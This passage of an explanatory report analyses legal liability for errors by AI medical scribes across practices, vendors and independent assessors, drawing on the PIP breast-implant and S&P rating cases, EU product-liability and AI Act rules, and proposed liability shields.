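The patient could also argue that the practice was careless to buy this scribe. The scribe's place on a recognised list is evidence in the practice's favour, since a practice that cannot test scribes itself acts reasonably by using someone else's tests. But it is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution.

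The list also protects a buyer only as far as someone has checked the products on it. NHS England endorses no supplier on its registry of AI scribes and makes only "preliminary completion checks", so a practice that cites the registry can show little more than that the vendor filled in the forms.

A list of approved tools can count against buyers who ignore it. In June 2025, according to Surrey and Sussex LMCs, which represent local GPs, NHS England told the health service not to use AI scribes that fail its standards. A practice that bought one after that would struggle to justify the purchase. Ignoring the conditions of an approval can also count against a buyer. If the assessor approved a scribe for everything except interpreted consultations, and a practice used it with a patient who spoke through an interpreter, the approval becomes evidence against the practice.

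The patient may also argue that the practice skipped the local check that the assessor recommended, but she then has to show that the check would probably have prevented her injury. If the scribe confuses drugs in one note out of 500, a silent run of 200 cases has only a 33% chance of catching the error, so a court applying the "more likely than not" standard would reject the argument. The chance passes 50% only if the error occurs in more than about one note out of 289, and even then she has to show that the practice would have acted on what it found. Skipping the check is therefore a greater legal risk with common errors than with rare ones.

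### Contract terms that shift the loss

Vendors' standard contracts often contain three terms that leave the buyer with most of the bill:

- a cap on what the vendor will pay, often a year's fees
- a promise by the buyer to check every output, which lets the vendor blame any error on the buyer
- an indemnity, under which the buyer covers the vendor's losses if a patient sues the vendor

Suppose the patient wins £150,000 from the practice, and the practice and the vendor are equally to blame. Without a cap, the practice could recover £75,000 from the vendor. If the practice pays £2,000 a year for the scribe and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, it recovers £2,000 and bears the remaining £148,000. The patient is not a party to the contract, so the cap does not reduce what she can claim. English law also prevents a vendor from using a contract to avoid liability to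 her for its own negligence, but gives businesses more freedom to divide the cost between themselves. A state scheme usually covers clinical negligence claims against English GPs, but a private clinic or a school has to rely on its own insurer.

A single practice has little chance of changing these terms. A group of 500 practices that each pay £2,000 a year brings the vendor £1 million and can reasonably ask for a liability cap of several million pounds, backed by insurance. NHS England also advises buyers to settle in the contract who is responsible for anything they customise, such as note templates. Otherwise the vendor can blame an error on the practice's template.

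### Data protection duties

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK equivalent, the practice is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the patient's data. The vendor is usually its *processor*, which handles the data on the practice's instructions. A controller must take reasonable steps to keep data accurate, and a wrong drug in a medical record is inaccurate data.

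The GDPR allows one DPIA to cover a set of similar uses that carry similar risks, so a buyers' group may commission a central one. But each practice remains responsible for its own use. Microsoft, for example, gives public bodies a DPIA template for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product SURF assessed for Dutch education. Microsoft says customers must adapt the text to how they configure and use the product, and that they remain responsible for meeting the legal requirements.

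The patient has to show that the practice broke the GDPR, that she suffered damage and that the breach caused it to win compensation. One wrong note doesn't prove a breach, since the law does not require perfect records. But if the central DPIA lists wrong notes as a risk and gives "clinicians review every note" as the safeguard, and the practice never checked that they did, she has a good argument that it broke the law. A practice that adopted the document and trained its doctors to follow it has a much stronger defence. If the vendor also broke its duties, the patient can claim the full amount from either of them, and the two then divide the cost.

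### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for *deployers*, the institutions that use an AI system, when the Act classes the system as high-risk. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems, such as software that grades students or decides who gets public benefits. In similar cases, the Act lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but the deployer must update it if something relevant has changed. A school could therefore use another school's assessment of the same marking tool, but it has to decide whether its pupils and its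 use of the grades are similar enough. If it already has a DPIA, the rights assessment only needs to add what the DPIA left out.

An ordinary scribe would probably not count as high-risk. One that suggests diagnoses could count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent certification, but the duty to assess its impact on fundamental rights would not apply. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, such as education and public benefits, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

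The Act does not give an injured patient a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but dropped it in 2025, so a breach of the Act would mostly serve as evidence in a claim under national law.

### The vendor

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make the vendor easier to sue, because the patient does not need to prove that the vendor was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage she suffered. The directive expressly covers software, including AI. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December.

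Many countries are likely to miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. A patient in a late country normally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, so she would have to use the older national law for now. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*, but the rest of the UK still relies on a 1987 Act that does not clearly cover software supplied online.

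A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive lowers the patient's burden of proof. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose its evidence, and if the vendor refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that the defect or the causal link is likely. The vendor may rebut these presumptions.

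The vendor could defend itself in several ways.

- **The doctor should have checked.** The vendor can argue that people are only entitled to expect a draft. But if the scribe is found defective, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient. The vendor can only try to recover part of the money from the practice.
- **The note is information.** The directive does not treat information as a product, and in 2021 the EU's top court ruled that a newspaper with harmful health advice was not a defective product. A vendor might compare a wrong note to that article. The patient would reply that she is suing over the software that wrote the note, which the directive does cover. No court has settled this for scribes.
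- **The scribe is older than the new law.** A scribe that was on sale before 9 December 2026 falls under the old rules, but an update that changes it substantially counts as a new product. A new underlying model might well qualify, which is another reason for the buyer to record the date of each model change.

A place on a voluntary list is no defence under the directive, and may even raise the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. The assessor's results may also help the patient, because a published count of wrong drug names is evidence she would otherwise have to get from the vendor.

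The practice cannot recover its own losses under the directive, such as the cost of replacing the scribe, because only individuals can claim under it. The directive does not make the assessor liable either, since an assessor neither makes nor sells the product. A claim against the assessor has to show fault, and the best guides to such a claim are two sets of cases from outside AI.

### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

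The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with a cheap, unauthorised silicone gel. Under EU law, PIP needed approval from a *notified body*, a private organisation that a government has designated to assess medical devices, and it chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

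The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) concerns Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and claimed €40,000 from TÜV. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV visited the factory eight times, always by appointment, but never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud by checking the delivery notes and invoices. The German courts rejected her claim twice, reasoning that certification did not exist to protect patients and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU court to interpret the law.

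The EU court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But it does have a duty "to be alert", and if there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The judges reasoned that those obligations would be meaningless if the body were free to do nothing when it had such evidence. They also held that the purpose of a notified body's work is to protect the people who end up with the device. National law decides whether those people can claim compensation. TÜV had to carry liability insurance, but the court did not accept that this alone gave patients a right to sue.

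National courts then reached opposite results. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because it saw nothing that should have alerted TÜV. In France, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court, overturned that ruling in 2018. In a separate case in 2021, the Aix court found TÜV liable. According to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), TÜV should have compared the amount of gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made. The mismatch would have called for unannounced visits, which would have exposed the fraud.

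The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) upheld that reasoning. PIP bought none of the authorised gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV argued that it had no duty to check the accounts without a warning sign, that comparing gel purchases with implant production was complicated, and that reported rupture rates had been normal until late 2009. The court answered that the auditors had admitted checking the purchasing department's accounts, and that the mismatch in those accounts was itself an obvious warning sign.

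The judges did overturn part of the ruling. The appeal court had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002. The appeal court had also found that TÜV should have noticed the fraud at an audit in November 2004, and a certifier can hardly be liable for missing a fraud before it could have noticed it. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) had also held TÜV liable only for a limited period, and the Cour de cassation overturned that limit too, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*.

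The Aix court awarded 13,456 women a provisional €3,000 each for anxiety, about €40 million in total, and ordered medical examinations to determine the rest of their compensation. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the certified model. A patient harmed by an AI scribe could face the same difficulty, so each note should record which product and version drafted it.

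An AI assessor is in a similar position to TÜV if its files contain the warning sign. Suppose a scribe writes the wrong drug in one note out of 500. A test on 300 recordings has only a 45% chance of including such an error, so a harmed patient could not show that a careful test would probably have caught it. But if twelve practices have already reported that the scribe confuses drug names, the assessor cannot claim that it did not know. Collecting fault reports therefore makes the assessor more useful but also more exposed to liability.

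An assessor could reduce this exposure by not collecting reports, so the buyers' group should require it to collect them. The comparison with notified bodies is also limited, because EU law gives those bodies their powers and duties and an implant can't go on sale without their approval, while an assessor of scribes usually has only a contract with its buyers. A court might find it harder to conclude that such an assessor works to protect patients.

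### Standard and Poor's and the Australian councils

Patients sued TÜV, but buyers can also sue an assessor for their own losses. Thirteen councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of a financial product in 2006 and 2007. The bank ABN Amro had created the product, and the rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) had rated it AAA, its highest grade. By the end of 2008 the councils had lost more than 90% of that money. They sued S&P, the bank and Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), the company that had sold them the product.

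In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012), the trial judge in the Federal Court of Australia described how S&P's assessment of a financial product failed. For an AAA grade, the product had to default in fewer than 0.728% of simulations. ABN Amro hired S&P, pressed it to use the bank's own assumptions and told it five times in writing that the relevant market's past volatility was 15%. The true figure was about 28%, which S&P could easily have calculated but didn't. With that figure, the product could not have earned the grade.

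By the time S&P rated the version the councils bought, it had decided that 15% was too low and it should use 25%. But the bank described this version as a copy of an earlier one, so S&P gave it the same grade without running the model. The judge found that no reasonably competent agency could have done so. An AI assessor makes the same mistake if it extends its approval to a new version because the vendor says little has changed.

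The judge held S&P liable for negligence and for misleading the councils. She rejected the argument that the councils were partly to blame and divided the loss equally among S&P, the bank and LGFS. In 2014 three appeal judges upheld the main findings. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest*, this is believed to be the first case in which a court gave judgment against a rating agency on these grounds.

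S&P had no contract with the councils and did not know their names. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) explains that S&P still owed them a duty of care because it knew that investors in this product would rely on the rating, and what kind of loss they would suffer if the rating was careless. The rating was also the only information available on the product's creditworthiness, and no council could "second-guess" it. Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims* quotes the appeal judges as saying that council officers "could never have asked the right questions".

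Small buyers of AI tools have an even stronger argument on most of these points. The assessor has a list of its members, knows that they joined because they can't test tools themselves, and may be their only independent source of information. Larger buyers may have a weaker argument. The law firm CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* suggests that a duty is much harder to establish if the investors could assess the risk themselves or pay someone to do it, or if the product is fairly simple. A hospital group with its own data analysts might therefore lose a case that a two-doctor practice would win.

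The outcome could also differ by country. *Liability of credit rating agencies* (De Bruyne, 2016) compares the Australian case with American ones, in which the constitutional right to free speech can protect a rating as an opinion.

LGFS's share of the blame is a warning to buyers' groups. Associations of councils had set the company up and owned it until 2004, and councils still trusted it to act in their interests. The judge found that LGFS had a conflict of interest because it was losing business and needed new products to sell, and that it did not disclose this conflict. A buyers' group that earns a commission from vendors on its list would be in much the same position.

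The two sets of cases also differ on who bears the loss when one defendant can't pay. The Australian judge made each defendant liable for a third of the councils' loss, though the appeal judges limited this kind of division to certain claims. If a court divides a patient's £150,000 claim in the same way between a practice, a vendor and an assessor, and the vendor is bankrupt, she may lose £50,000. In the French cases PIP was bankrupt, but the women could still claim from the certifier. Holding each party liable for the whole amount protects patients better, but it leaves the assessor to pay a bankrupt vendor's share.

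### Laws that settle the question in advance

Legislators can decide in advance how much weight an approval carries. The 2022 US law on FedRAMP does this for government buyers of cloud services. When an agency decides whether to use a service, it must presume that the security assessment in the FedRAMP file is adequate. But the law states that each agency remains responsible for its own information security.

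The presumption therefore takes away much of an agency's freedom to investigate a product but leaves the agency responsible for it. This arrangement is defensible if the central review is good, but it was a poor one for GCC High, which FedRAMP approved despite its reviewers' lack of confidence. The law applies only to agencies and does not decide whether a person harmed by a breach can sue the vendor.

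Some US proposals go further and protect the vendor. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations designated by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications. The original version would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year. In Congress, the RISE Act of 2025 would have protected developers of tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published enough technical information about those tools. Congress did not pass it that year. Since 2018, a narrower Ohio law has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches.

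Supporters of liability shields argue that courts are slow and unpredictable, and that juries are poorly placed to judge AI models. A shield would also give vendors a reason to accept testing, which matters because CHAI's laboratories attracted few vendors.

Opponents reply that protecting the vendor shifts the loss to the patient or the practice. It also weakens the vendor's incentive to fix known faults. Suppose a vendor could remove an error for $300,000. If it expects the error to injure ten patients, and half of them to win $100,000 each, leaving the error in place would cost $500,000, so the vendor fixes it. If a certificate blocks four of those five claims, the expected cost falls to $100,000, which is less than the cost of the fix.

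A liability shield would also make the certificate most valuable to the vendors most likely to be sued, and those vendors would look for the most lenient certifier. The audits in Gujarat suggest that assessors are more lenient when the firms they assess choose and pay them. A shield would need safeguards like those that worked there, such as assigned assessors and repeat tests.

A weaker protection might keep most of the benefit. A court could presume that a certified vendor took reasonable care, but let the patient show otherwise. The presumption would lapse if the vendor had withheld information or changed the model without telling the assessor. Vendors would still gain something from honest certification.

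### What liability costs the assessor

If a court makes assessors pay for their mistakes, they will charge more. Suppose a wrongly approved scribe injures 20 patients, who win $250,000 each, and the assessor has to pay a third of the $5 million total. If it wrongly approves one tool in 25, its expected liability is about $67,000 per tool, more than the $60,000 cost of the examination in the earlier example. An assessor without insurance would have to refuse the work or add so many disclaimers that its verdicts would not help a clinic choose a scribe. Split among 500 buyers, however, the extra cost is about $133 each. A group of that size can afford an assessor that accepts liability for its verdicts, while a group of a dozen probably needs a low cap on the assessor's liability or a public body to share the risk.

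### Assigning the tasks

Disputes are easier to settle if each task belongs to one party before anything goes wrong.

| Task | Responsible party | Record to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the assessor true and complete information | Vendor | Signed answers and supporting documents |
| Announce model changes in advance | Vendor | Dated notices |
| Test each version and state the approved uses | Assessor | Results, version and test date |
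| Follow up contradictions in the vendor's files | Assessor | What it noticed and what it did |
| Compare the approved uses with its own | Buyer | A short signed statement |
| Run the local check and adapt the DPIA | Buyer | Results and the adapted document |
| Read and correct each note before signing | Clinician | The software's log of edits and sign-off |
| Report faults | Buyer's named owner of the tool | A copy of each report |
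| Collect fault reports and warn every buyer | Assessor | Dates of reports and warnings |
| Correct the fault in the product | Vendor | What changed, and in which version |

The agreement between the assessor and the buyers cannot bind the vendor, so the vendor's tasks belong in its contract with the buyers. The assessor and the buyers could include the following points in their own agreement.

- **Reliance.** The assessor accepts that members will rely on its verdict for the uses it names, and promises reasonable care in reaching it. It does not add a general disclaimer that takes this back.
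- **Independent calculation.** The assessor recalculates or tests any vendor figure that would change the verdict if it were wrong, and says which figures it has taken on trust.
- **Warning signs.** If the assessor finds a contradiction in its files, or receives a set number of similar fault reports, it investigates within ten working days and tells members what it found. Three reports of a wrong drug might be enough.
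- **Members' duties.** Each member stays within the approved uses, completes the local check and reports faults. A member that doesn't bears the share of a loss that its own failure caused.
- **Cap and insurance.** The assessor's liability to members has a cap, for example $5 million per tool, and it carries insurance for that amount. The cap does not apply to fraud or to faults that the assessor knowingly concealed.
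- **Patients, pupils and the public.** Nothing in the agreement limits what an injured person can claim. The assessor and the members agree only on how to divide the cost.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The assessor and the group publish any payment they receive from a vendor, including commission on sales.
- **Records.** The assessor keeps its test files, with version numbers, for as long as an injured person can sue. Under the EU's revised directive that is normally up to 10 years after the product went on sale, and up to 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear. The agreement names who takes over the files if the assessor closes.
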